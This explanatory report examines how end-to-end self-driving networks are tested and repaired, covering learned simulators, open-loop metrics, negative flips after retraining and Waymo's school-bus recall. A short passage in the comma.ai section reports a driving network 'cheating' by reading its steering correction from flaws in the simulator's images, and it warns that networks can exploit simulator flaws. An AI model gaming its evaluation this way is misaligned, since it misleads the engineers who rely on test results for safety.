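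One reply is to give the guard more options than braking. Mobileye's Fallback plans a complete path, so it could in principle keep driving when the Primary plans to stop, but only if the Guardian treats a needless stop as a fault. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that looks for a recovery manoeuvre when it rejects the driver's plans, checks the manoeuvre before starting it, and replans or brakes if the manoeuvre stalls. It falls back on plain braking only when no manoeuvre passes the check, and that braking does not carry the same assurance. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework* adds a check on whether the car can still complete its trip, which a permanent stop would fail. But its current version checks a rule-based planner, and its fallback slows the car down.

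Engineers could also set a lower limit on u, so that the car may not brake hard on a motorway when the road ahead is empty. The guard would then have to detect that the road is empty, and if it were wrong it would overrule a network that was braking for a real lorry. At 30 m/s that mistake would usually be worse than an unneeded stop, so the guard would have to drop the limit whenever any sensor detected an obstacle. In a camera-only car, the shadow that caused the network's error could easily cause the same error in the guard, and the car would still stop. Lidar does not register a shadow as an object, so the rule would work better in a car that has it.

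## Whether simulated driving can stand in for the road

A driving network and any safeguard around it must cope with dangers that few cars ever meet. Developers can't collect enough examples of these on the road, since measuring a death rate alone takes hundreds of millions of miles, and they can't send a child running in front of a real car. In a simulator, they can repeat that scene a thousand times, or drive under the same bridge with the sun at every height. Much of the dispute over end-to-end driving networks therefore depends on whether simulator results hold on the road.

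### Scores against a recording

The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, which needs no simulator. Engineers feed the network recorded video and measure how far its planned path lies from the one the human driver took. The next frame always comes from the recording, whatever the network does. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the network commands, and the next frame shows the view from the car's new position.

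Suppose a car travels along a straight motorway at 30 metres a second and the network steers every half second. Each time, it turns the car 0.1 degrees too far to the left. Over the next 15 metres this puts the car 15 × sin 0.1° ≈ 0.026 metres off the driver's path. An open-loop test returns the car to that path before each step, so it records an error of 2.6 centimetres every time, which looks excellent. In a closed-loop test the angles add up, and after *n* steps the car is off by

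y = 0.026 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 0.026 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 metres

Now take a second network that also errs by 0.1 degrees at every step, but alternately to the left and to the right.

| Time | Open-loop error of either network | Position of the car that always errs left | Position of the car that alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.03 m | 0.03 m | 0.03 m |
| 2 s | 0.03 m | 0.26 m | 0.05 m |
| 4 s | 0.03 m | 0.94 m | 0.10 m |
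| 6 s | 0.03 m | 2.04 m | 0.16 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane, so the first car crosses the line within four seconds. The second stays near the middle, even though the two networks have the same open-loop score. A real network can steer back towards the centre, but only if its training covered off-centre positions.

Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. A network that drives slowly through a puddle scores badly if the recorded driver went round it. The recorded traffic also can't react to what the network does.

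*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) compares published results for seven networks tested both open-loop, against recorded paths, and in closed-loop simulation. The network closest to the recorded paths had the second-lowest Driving Score in simulation (38, against 66 for the best). The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. Recalculating the correlation from the listed figures gives about −0.14. With seven networks, neither value differs reliably from zero. The paper also cites earlier work in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results of its day.

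A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores the next four seconds of the planned path on collisions, staying on the road and progress. Its total score predicted closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight networks. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision score, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. The network with the best collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow cars. The closed-loop tests also ran in the CARLA simulator, so even the 0.90 correlation shows only that one artificial test predicts another.

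### How a learned simulator works

Engineers build simulators such as CARLA by hand, modelling every road and vehicle, and the results look artificial to a network trained on real video. A learned simulator generates the video itself. Elluswamy described it as turning round the pairs of views and actions that Tesla already collects. The driving network learns which action follows from a view, and the simulator learns which view follows from an action:

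driving network: aₜ = π(o₁ … oₜ)
simulator: oₜ₊₁ = s(o₁ … oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the camera view at moment *t* and aₜ is the action. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator at comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot.

1. Engineers cut recorded drives into clips and match each frame with the car's motion. comma.ai used up to 400,000 clips of one minute each, at five frames a second.
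2. The training procedure covers a frame with random noise and adjusts the simulator's weights until it can restore the frame from the earlier ones and the car's motion.
3. To begin a simulated drive, engineers load about two seconds of real recording.
4. The driving network takes in these frames and outputs steering and acceleration. A vehicle model, which imitates delayed steering, wind and similar effects, converts them into the car's next position.
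5. The simulator starts from pure noise and produces the frame a camera would record from that position. The new frame joins the history, the oldest one drops out, and the loop returns to step 4.

The simulator's frames become its next input, so small flaws in them can build up, just as steering errors do. Goff and colleagues made the simulator more tolerant of these flaws by corrupting the earlier frames in some of the training clips.

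Tesla's simulator generates video for eight 5-megapixel cameras at once and keeps the views consistent. Elluswamy showed drives lasting from about a minute to six minutes. In one, engineers took a recorded scene and made another car cut across the Tesla's path, while the rest of the traffic moved as before. They can also rerun old failures with a newer network. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of Tesla's three main problems, partly because a network with an excellent open-loop score may not drive well. But his talk included no figures on how often results in the simulator matched those on the road.

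### comma.ai's experiments

Goff and colleagues trained three versions of a steering network. One only imitated recorded drivers, one practised in the learned simulator, and one practised in a "reprojective" simulator. The reprojective simulator takes a recorded image, estimates the distance to everything in it and shifts the picture to match the car's new position. This works for deviations of up to about four metres, but the other cars don't react, and reflections and headlights look wrong.

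When a car drifts in a simulator, training needs a correct action that no human driver recorded. comma.ai gets this action from a planning model that also receives one second of the recording from later in the drive. The planning model works out a path from the car's current position to that later point, and the driving network learns to steer along it.

All three versions were then tested in closed loop in MetaDrive, a third simulator not used in their training. The two versions trained in simulation were also released to openpilot users for driving on real roads.

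| Result | Imitation only | Reprojective simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop error (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Trips on real roads | none | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of distance with the system on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The version of the network with the best open-loop score failed most of the driving tests. This is strong evidence against relying on open-loop scores, because the three versions differed only in their training and MetaDrive gave neither of the other simulators an advantage.

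The road data, from 500 users over about two months, support a weaker conclusion, that people were willing to keep the system on. Goff and colleagues report no crashes or driver corrections. The networks controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control handled the speed, so the trial could not have shown whether the networks would stop unnecessarily. Comma.ai did not release the imitation-only version, so nobody knows how much worse it would have done on the road.

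comma.ai also ran into two ways in which a simulator can mislead. The flaws in a reprojected image grow with the car's distance from the recorded path, so the driving network could read its correction from the flaws and ignore the road. Goff and colleagues call this cheating. They countered it by adding noise that limits the information the image-processing part can pass on to roughly 700 bits.

The learned simulator had a different fault. When the researchers commanded a half-metre shift to one side, the generated video showed a smaller one on average over 1,500 runs. A test in such a simulator would make steering errors look milder than they are. The simulator also received the later part of the recording, and in one published example it turned a traffic light green to match it. That does little harm in lane-keeping practice, but in a safety test the simulator could turn the light green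 for a car that was about to run a red light.

### Simulators trained on safe driving

Elluswamy said that almost any driving can be used to train a simulator, even if it isn't good driving. But fleet recordings contain very few cars that steer off the road or into a lorry. A simulator trained on these recordings has little basis for showing what happens when a car does this, and it often shows the car carrying on safely.

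In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by adding dangerous driving from CARLA to the training data. They used about 4 million clips of ordinary driving from the web, 85,000 clips of real driving with recorded actions, and 88,000 clips from CARLA. A competent program drove in some of the CARLA clips. In others, software picked the steering and speed at random, which produced crashes and trips off the road. Each clip lasts 4.9 seconds.

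The ReSim paper measures how closely generated video follows a commanded path, using 540 scenes from a Waymo dataset not used in training. The measurement is imperfect and gives an error of 0.58 even for real video. Vista, an earlier simulator, scored 1.89. ReSim scored 1.18 without the CARLA clips in its training data and 0.86 with them. The CARLA clips made up 2% of the training clips and removed about half of the error above 0.58.

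In another experiment, ReSim helped choose between the plans of two driving networks. Yang and colleagues picked 300 difficult scenes in which one network's plan failed and the other's succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each plan, and a third network, trained on CARLA's penalty points, scored the videos. The software then chose the plan with the better score.

| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
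| Always the same network | 47 to 48 |
| Vista's videos | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Using Vista's videos to choose between plans worked less well than averaging the plans. The extra clips clearly helped ReSim, but using it was still much worse than always choosing the best plan.

Neither experiment shows that ReSim simulates crashes accurately. The 540 scenes used the paths of real, mostly careful drivers. For dangerous paths, Yang and colleagues had no real recordings to compare the videos with, so they asked people which videos looked more realistic and followed the path better. CARLA's hand-written physics probably strongly influences what ReSim generates after a collision. Yang and colleagues did not test ReSim against driving on the road.

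Xiaomi has since taken a similar approach. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports adding collisions and road departures from three conventional simulation tools, along with hazards that a video generator inserted into 10,000 ordinary driving scenes.

### Measured agreement with the road

Few researchers have directly compared simulated driving with driving on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight tested an end-to-end driving system.

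The most relevant result comes from Xiaomi, whose engineers ran six versions of a driving network both in a learned simulator and in real cars. For hazardous lane changes and for braking too late, the simulator ranked the versions in the same order as the road tests. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score in the simulator went with fewer failures on the road. This is encouraging, but with only six versions the correlations are very uncertain. Ignoring the sign, their 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98. Xiaomi gives these two kinds of failure as examples and does not report how the others compared.

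NVIDIA researchers used a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, which is an easier task than generating new ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared 138 real drives through intersections with simulations of the same drives by the same network. The distance to the nearest vehicle agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. They used the matched pairs to correct the average from another 781 simulated drives. The correction shrinks the variance of the estimate to the fraction

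1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation, n the number of matched pairs and k the number of extra simulations. For these figures the fraction is about 0.16, close to the 0.17 they measured. Without the simulator they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. If the correlation had been 0.5, the variance would have fallen by only a fifth. In a test with a four-legged robot it was 0.07, and the simulator was almost useless until they trained a further network to correct its output.

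The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that rare, severe events need separate study. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, there is no way to calculate how well simulated crashes match real ones.

Even a simulator that closely matches real driving may be too inaccurate to test for rare failures. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a driving network real images and the same images after processing by a simulator. The planned position four seconds ahead changed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames. But the network makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a 1% disagreement would mean about one changed decision per minute of driving. A simulator with that error rate can't test whether a car makes fewer than one unneeded stop per million kilometres.

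Ranking networks is also easier than measuring how often each one fails. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) used a learned simulator to test four versions of a robot arm's control network on opening and closing drawers.

| Version | Success in the simulator | Success in separate real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Least trained | 13.9% | 0% |
| Second | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Third | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Most trained | 69.4% | 87.1% |

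The simulator ranked the versions in the right order, but a useless network had some successes in it, and the second and third versions looked nearly equal. A developer could use such results to pick a version for road tests, but not to support the failure rate required in a safety case.

### Faults that a simulator can hide

A simulator can report failures that would not happen on the road, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false alarms. It can also miss real failures, which creates false confidence. False alarms waste engineers' time, but a test track will usually expose them. Missed failures are much harder to discover because engineers have no reason to repeat a passed test on the track.

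False confidence is most likely when the simulator and the driving network have the same weakness, for example because both were trained on the same fleet's recordings. If few of these recordings show low sun under a bridge, the network may handle the shadow badly and the simulator may never produce it. The simulator could also mask an error that the network does make, such as braking hard for a shadow. In recorded motorway driving, hard braking nearly always occurs with a slow vehicle ahead, so a simulator may learn this association and add a slow lorry to the next few frames. The unneeded stop would then look like good driving.

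More simulated driving doesn't reveal faults that the simulator can't reproduce. Suppose a network has one dangerous failure per million kilometres and the simulator can reproduce 90% of them. Once engineers have corrected everything the simulator reveals, one failure per 10 million kilometres remains, even if the simulated cars drive another billion kilometres. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues do not accept tests that share modelling errors as independent evidence. A second simulator may reveal some of the missing failures, though two simulators can produce the same results and still differ from the road.

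A network trained against a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, as one did at comma.ai. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator that ranks familiar networks correctly may misrank a network that exploits the simulator's flaws or enters unfamiliar situations. Xiaomi's six versions came from one company, so the agreement between their simulated and road results may not carry over to a network of a different design.

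### Qualifying a simulator for a safety case

Unlike a conventional simulator, a learned simulator has no equations that engineers can check against physics, so a developer has to show separately that its results are reliable. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence, each of which requires the one below. For the unneeded stop, the levels would look something like this.

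| Level | What the developer shows | For the unneeded stop |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | The motorway, bridge and shadow look right |
| L1 | The video responds to the car's actions | The car slows down when the network brakes |
| L2 | Results are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses other cases | It handles dry motorways by day for ten seconds and rejects unfamiliar lighting |
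| L3 | Engineers can separate the simulator's failures from the network's | They can tell whether a flicker in the generated video caused the stop |
| L4 | Within those conditions, results match the road | Versions that stop needlessly in the simulator also do so in real cars |

Only L4 would make a simulated pass count as evidence of safety. Xiaomi's correlations are evidence of this type, but the company has not published the limits that L2 requires.

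Oefinger and colleagues tested two openly available simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), on the lower levels, using 400 clips. Vista's video was slightly more realistic by the usual measure, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of cases, against 54% for Epona. Guessing would give 12.5%. The average deviation from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. A car braking from 30 metres a second at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so neither simulator stayed accurate long enough to show the whole of an unneeded stop. Both were also poor at showing a car starting or stopping. Newer industrial simulators may well do better, but a six-minute video that looks consistent is only evidence for L0.

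For L4, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for tests that run the same scenes in simulation and on the road and publish all four combinations of passes and failures. An invented example with 1,000 scenes shows why an overall rate of agreement isn't enough.

| | Fails in the simulator | Passes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the road | 4 | 6 |
| Passes on the road | 5 | 985 |

Simulated and real driving agree in 98.9% of scenes, but the simulator misses six of the ten real failures. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator misses no more than one failure in ten, a developer would need it to reproduce all of about 30 real failures. The developer could collect 30 unneeded stops from a large fleet and stage near misses on a test track. Fatal crashes are too rare for this, so the developer would have to argue that a simulator that predicts near misses correctly also predicts crashes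 correctly.

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing simulated with physical tests and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also checks simulations against physical tests, but it allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. This makes its procedure of little use for an end-to-end driving network, where the fault may be that the network misreads the camera image.

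The comparison also goes out of date when a developer retrains the driving network or the simulator, because different flaws in the video may start to matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest repeating only the road comparisons whose results the change could affect, but they leave the method to future research.

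## Whether one failure can be fixed without causing others

Engineers fix an end-to-end driving network by changing its training, which can also change how it drives in situations it already handled well. Elluswamy expects that a large enough network won't have this problem, but in experiments on smaller networks, updates often caused about as many failures as they fixed, and sometimes more.

### From a driver's report to a new release

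Suppose a driver reports the unneeded stop. Engineers first try to reproduce it by running the saved video through the same version of the network to see whether it brakes again. Then they start the scene a few seconds earlier in a simulator to see whether the car stops completely or recovers. If the network doesn't brake in either run, the fault may lie in the hardware or the timing of the inputs, which retraining would not fix.

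Next they have to decide what kind of failure it was. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou Tiancheng, technology chief of the self-driving company Pony.ai, distinguishes four kinds, each of which needs a different repair. Here is how each applies to the unneeded stop.

| What went wrong | In the unneeded stop | What engineers would change |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The network treats the shadow as a lorry | The examples of shadows and lorries |
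| Intent | It registers an empty road but plans to stop anyway | The examples of stopping, or the rewards for it |
| Execution | It plans to slow slightly but the car brakes hard | The control of the brakes |
| Predicted response of traffic | It wrongly expects a car in the next lane to cut in | The simulator in which it practised |

Lou warns that unless a team distinguishes perception failures from planning failures, it can keep adding data and weights and learn very little about what needs fixing. This is hard to do in a single network, because no boundary separates perceiving a lorry from planning to stop for it. Auxiliary outputs may hint at which kind of failure occurred, if they reflect what made the car brake.

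Suppose engineers conclude that the fault lies in perception. They search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes and find 2,000 clips of cars driving under bridges in low sun. These are only 0.02% of the 10 million clips in the training set, too few to have much influence. If the training procedure draws each of them 100 times as often, they make up about 2% of the examples. But the network is then trained on many dark shapes for which nobody brakes, so engineers should also add clips of dark lorries for which drivers did brake.

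The engineers can now retrain the network from scratch on all the data, or fine-tune it, which means continuing training from the current weights on mostly new examples. Fine-tuning takes much less compute but is more likely to damage what the network has already learned.

Before release, engineers run the new version on stored failures. Elluswamy showed a year-old case in which a Tesla passed too close to a pedestrian. In the simulated rerun, the newer network began to move aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Tesla also keeps a balanced set of test scenes, because a random sample of its fleet's driving would be mostly uneventful motorway driving. Elluswamy called building this set "very tedious work".

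Finally, the developer releases the new version to a small part of the fleet. This catches common faults quickly, but rare ones take longer. If 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, they need 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per million kilometres, because that takes three million kilometres of driving.

### Why a repair spreads

A toy network with two weights shows how a repair can cause a new failure. It sets the brakes by the formula

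braking = a × (dark patch ahead) + b × (wheels visible)

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if not, and a braking value of 1 means full braking. The weights start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. A lorry has both features, so the car brakes fully for it. A shadow is only a dark patch, but the car still brakes at 0.6. Engineers want to bring this down to 0.

| Training | a | b | Braking for a shadow | Braking for a lorry | Braking for a lorry in fog, wheels hidden |
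|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| On shadows only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| On shadows and lorries | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Training on shadows alone lowers a, which the network also needed for lorries. Adding lorries to the training lets b take over that work. In a large network, a small training step on scene A changes the output for scene B by approximately

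Δf(B) ≈ −η × e × Σᵢ (∂f(A)/∂wᵢ) × (∂f(B)/∂wᵢ)

where η is the step size, e is the error on scene A (output minus target), and the sum runs over all the weights. Scene B stays the same only if no weight matters to both scenes or if the effects cancel out. A shadow and a lorry look alike to a camera, so they probably share many weights.

Researchers call it forgetting when new training erases something a network had learned. *H2C* (2025) measured it in a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. After the network was trained on further tasks without any protection against forgetting, its miss rate on the first task rose by 28.76%. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied driving models fine-tuned from general vision-language models. It compared how many of the important objects in 1,000 images of rare scenes each model reported before and after fine-tuning.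 The fine-tuned models kept between 30% and 74% of the original ability. The test asked the models to describe scenes in words, not to drive, so some may still react to objects they no longer mention.

The last column of the toy table shows a different problem, which better training can't solve. When fog hides a lorry's wheels, the toy network receives exactly the same input as it does from a shadow, so it must brake for both or for neither. In such ambiguous scenes, reducing false stops means missing more obstacles. If the training rewards penalise a missed obstacle 99 times as heavily as a false stop, the best policy is to brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle exceeds 1%. If engineers raise the penalty for false stops fivefold, that threshold rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 99), or 4.8%. Among 100,000 scenes between the two thresholds, with an average chance of 2.5%, the change removes 97,500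 false stops but makes the car miss 2,500 real obstacles. Only more information, such as a lidar reading or a longer look at the object, could reduce both kinds of error.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old version of a network passed and the new version fails. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of such cases among all N:

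NFR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1(old version passes i and new version fails i)

If the old version of a driving network passes 9,700 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,780, the net gain of 80 can hide new failures in scenarios that the old version passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,660 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 120 | 180 |

Here the update repaired 120 failures and caused 40 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 0.4%. The same net gain of 80 could come from 80 repairs and no new failures, or from 300 repairs and 220 new failures. These counts don't measure severity. The old version was safer if the 120 repaired failures were unneeded stops on quiet roads and the 40 new ones include missed pedestrians.

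Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such flips. It lowers the average error, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this does not constrain particular cases. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites earlier work that found many negative flips between two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Retraining on the same data would therefore cause some flips even without a repair.

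The most detailed measurements for driving come from *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). They updated two trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, with seven groups of recorded driving, one group after another. For each planner, they ran four training methods three times each, changing the random seed or the order of the groups. In closed-loop simulation, none of the 24 final versions was measurably better than the planner it started from.

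PlanTF initially passed 32 of the 56 scenarios used for this comparison. Across its 12 final versions combined, the updates turned 146 passes into failures (38% of the passes) and 56 failures into passes (19% of the failures). In the main runs, a single update to PlanTF changed the result of 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group used for that update, but the overall pass rate moved by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would have missed most of these changes. Some of the changes were due to chance, because two runs of the same method with different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

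These results show that more training on good driving can make a planner worse. They don't predict how often a repair of Tesla's network would go wrong, because these planners take in lists of objects, not video, and have only 2 million and 6 million weights. The new data were also ordinary recordings of human driving, not clips chosen to correct a known failure.

### Replaying old data

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep training on old examples alongside the new ones, as in the last row of the toy table. After each group, Li and colleagues stored 512 examples and added them to later training with a weight of 0.25:

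total error = error on new examples + 0.25 × error on stored examples

They combined this replay with small add-on modules and also tested the modules alone. Their fourth method, gradient projection, removes the part of each training step that would most affect earlier groups. In the toy network, it would lower a and raise b by equal amounts, which would leave the braking for a lorry unchanged. The table gives the main run of each method. The closed-loop score ranges from 0 to 1.

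| Method | PlanTF score (0.528 before) | Passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score (0.823 before) | Passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Add-on modules | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Modules with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Modules with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Replay clearly limited the damage. Most of Diffusion Planner's loss came from one group, labelled "stationary", although the labels describe the groups' contents only loosely. Training the add-on modules on this group last increased the average error in the planned path by about 8 metres on the other six groups. Replay removed nearly 99% of that increase. When the group came first, replay had no stored examples yet, so it could not help.

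None of the methods kept any of the planners' original training data. A carmaker normally has its old recordings, so it could protect more of a planner's earlier abilities than Li and colleagues did. When they trained each planner on all seven groups mixed together, it recovered much of the loss, but no closed-loop score rose above its starting value. Engineers cannot replay all the driving from a fleet that produces centuries of it every day, so they have to choose which old examples to keep, and they may leave out the ones on which a later update makes the planner worse.

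### Small add-on modules

An add-on module leaves the network's existing weights alone and trains a small number of new ones beside them. A common type, the low-rank adapter, replaces a table of weights W with

W + A × B ÷ r

where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is small. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 16, the adapter has 32,000 weights instead of a million. Engineers can remove it and get the old network back exactly.

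An adapter that is always on affects every scene, however few weights it has. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the adapter modules had less than 2% as many weights as the planners, yet they harmed Diffusion Planner more than retraining all its weights did. One of Mao and colleagues' models kept 64.3% of its ability to detect rare objects after full training and 64.6% with a low-rank adapter, but 79.0% when another component chose among several adapters according to the scene.

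In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to networks that drive from sensor data. They picked out the hardest 1% of training scenes and trained several adapters on them by reinforcement learning. In use, the software switches from the original network to the adapters only when they seem certain enough. This raised the total score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 87.0 to 91.6. Without this switching, the score was 89.7. Liu and colleagues report 41% less forgetting of individual cases than when reinforcement learning adjusted all the weights of the planning part.

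The results also depended on how often the software used the adapters, and were best when it used them in about half of the scenes. The total score was 90.1 when it used them in 2% of scenes and 90.3 when it used them in 83%.

The gain was smaller in closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, where the share of routes completed successfully rose from 67.3% to 69.5%. Success in emergency braking rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, but success in merging fell from 58.8% to 53.3%. This is the best published evidence for local repair of an end-to-end driving network, and even here the repair made one skill worse.

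### Penalising flips and editing weights

Engineers can also make negative flips costly during training. One method, which *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes, gives extra weight to the examples that the old version handled correctly. If the extra weight is β, training minimises

Σᵢ (1 + β × cᵢ) × errorᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the old version got example i right and 0 otherwise. A high β keeps more of the old behaviour but leaves less room for the repair. It also protects only the examples in the training set.

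Another method mixes the old and new weights directly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) uses this to reduce flips after an update:

w = (1 − α) × w_old + α × w_new

With α = 0.5, the toy network that trained only on shadows would brake at 0.3 for a shadow and 0.7 for a lorry, which is half of both the repair and the harm. A large network doesn't respond so simply. A mixture may keep most of the repair with few flips, but engineers have to test this each time. The evidence for both methods comes from classifiers, which put a label on each input, not from driving networks.

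Direct editing is a more ambitious method that calculates which weights produce an unwanted output and changes only those, without further training. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could start from a sentence about a named object. Nobody can yet specify "brakes under bridges in low sun" as precisely in a driving network, and an edit based on one clip might not work at the next bridge. Editing hasn't been tested in closed-loop driving, so developers can't yet rely on it for repairs.

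### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning penalises a network's own mistakes, so it can teach the network to avoid errors that human drivers never make, which imitation can't easily do. To fix the unneeded stop, engineers could simulate thousands of variations of the bridge scene and penalise hard braking when the road ahead is empty.

Whether fixing one failure causes others depends on what else the network is trained to do. When Liu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning and dropped the imitation of human drivers, the collision score improved from 98.1 to 99.0, but the progress score fell from 81.8 to 80.9 because the network had become overcautious. When they kept imitation in the training, the progress score rose to 84.3 and the collision score was 98.7. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to prevent collisions could therefore cause more unneeded stops, and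 should count both collisions and unneeded stops before and after training.

The training scenes came from recordings in which other traffic did not react to the car. This is a serious gap for unneeded stops, because the danger comes from how the drivers behind respond.

### A temporary restriction

Retraining takes time, and the fleet keeps driving with the fault. Meanwhile, a developer can add a rule that keeps the cars away from the situation that triggers it. Waymo did this after one of its empty robotaxis met a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood while engineers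 worked on a permanent repair. A second NHTSA recall notice describes a similar restriction on motorway driving, which Waymo imposed because its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed.

A restriction like this leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting. But it reduces the service the company can offer, and a detour has its own risks. It also works only if engineers know where or when the failure happens. For the unneeded stop, Tesla could disable its system near one bridge, but it would have to add a separate restriction for the next bridge unless engineers had identified the cause correctly.

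### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. From September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis drove past such buses. The problem began as a side effect of an update, and a repair did not end it. This is the best public record of such a repair, but it doesn't test repairing a single network, because Waymo's system is a hybrid with separately named functions.

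NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older features had not caused this problem until the change to prediction gave them different information.

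| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case; a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a repair outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair across its fleet in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin, Texas, while pupils are boarding |
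| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says media reports prompted the first investigation. In December, Waymo said it believed the repair had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed. It counted five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said the updates were in place, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout lasted until 17 November, but this can't explain the later violations. In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses for four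 hours, and two or three more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January.

The case of 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Even if the November repair worked as intended, it might not have prevented this.

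In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers the other cases either. The recall describes cars that stop or begin to stop and then proceed, but in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow. If Koopman is right, Waymo fixed only one of several causes. Koopman also speculates that the failures came from a move towards end-to-end learning, which he expects to be "unruly" in rare situations. Waymo's explanation could be correct without such a move, since a changed prediction can disrupt an older rule in any modular system.

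Waymo's engineers could name the function that had changed and the feature it disrupted. With a single network, they could still have found the release in which the failures began by running old versions on the same scenes, but they would have had no separate prediction method or yielding feature to examine. Waymo's design probably made the diagnosis faster, but it did not ensure that the diagnosis was complete.

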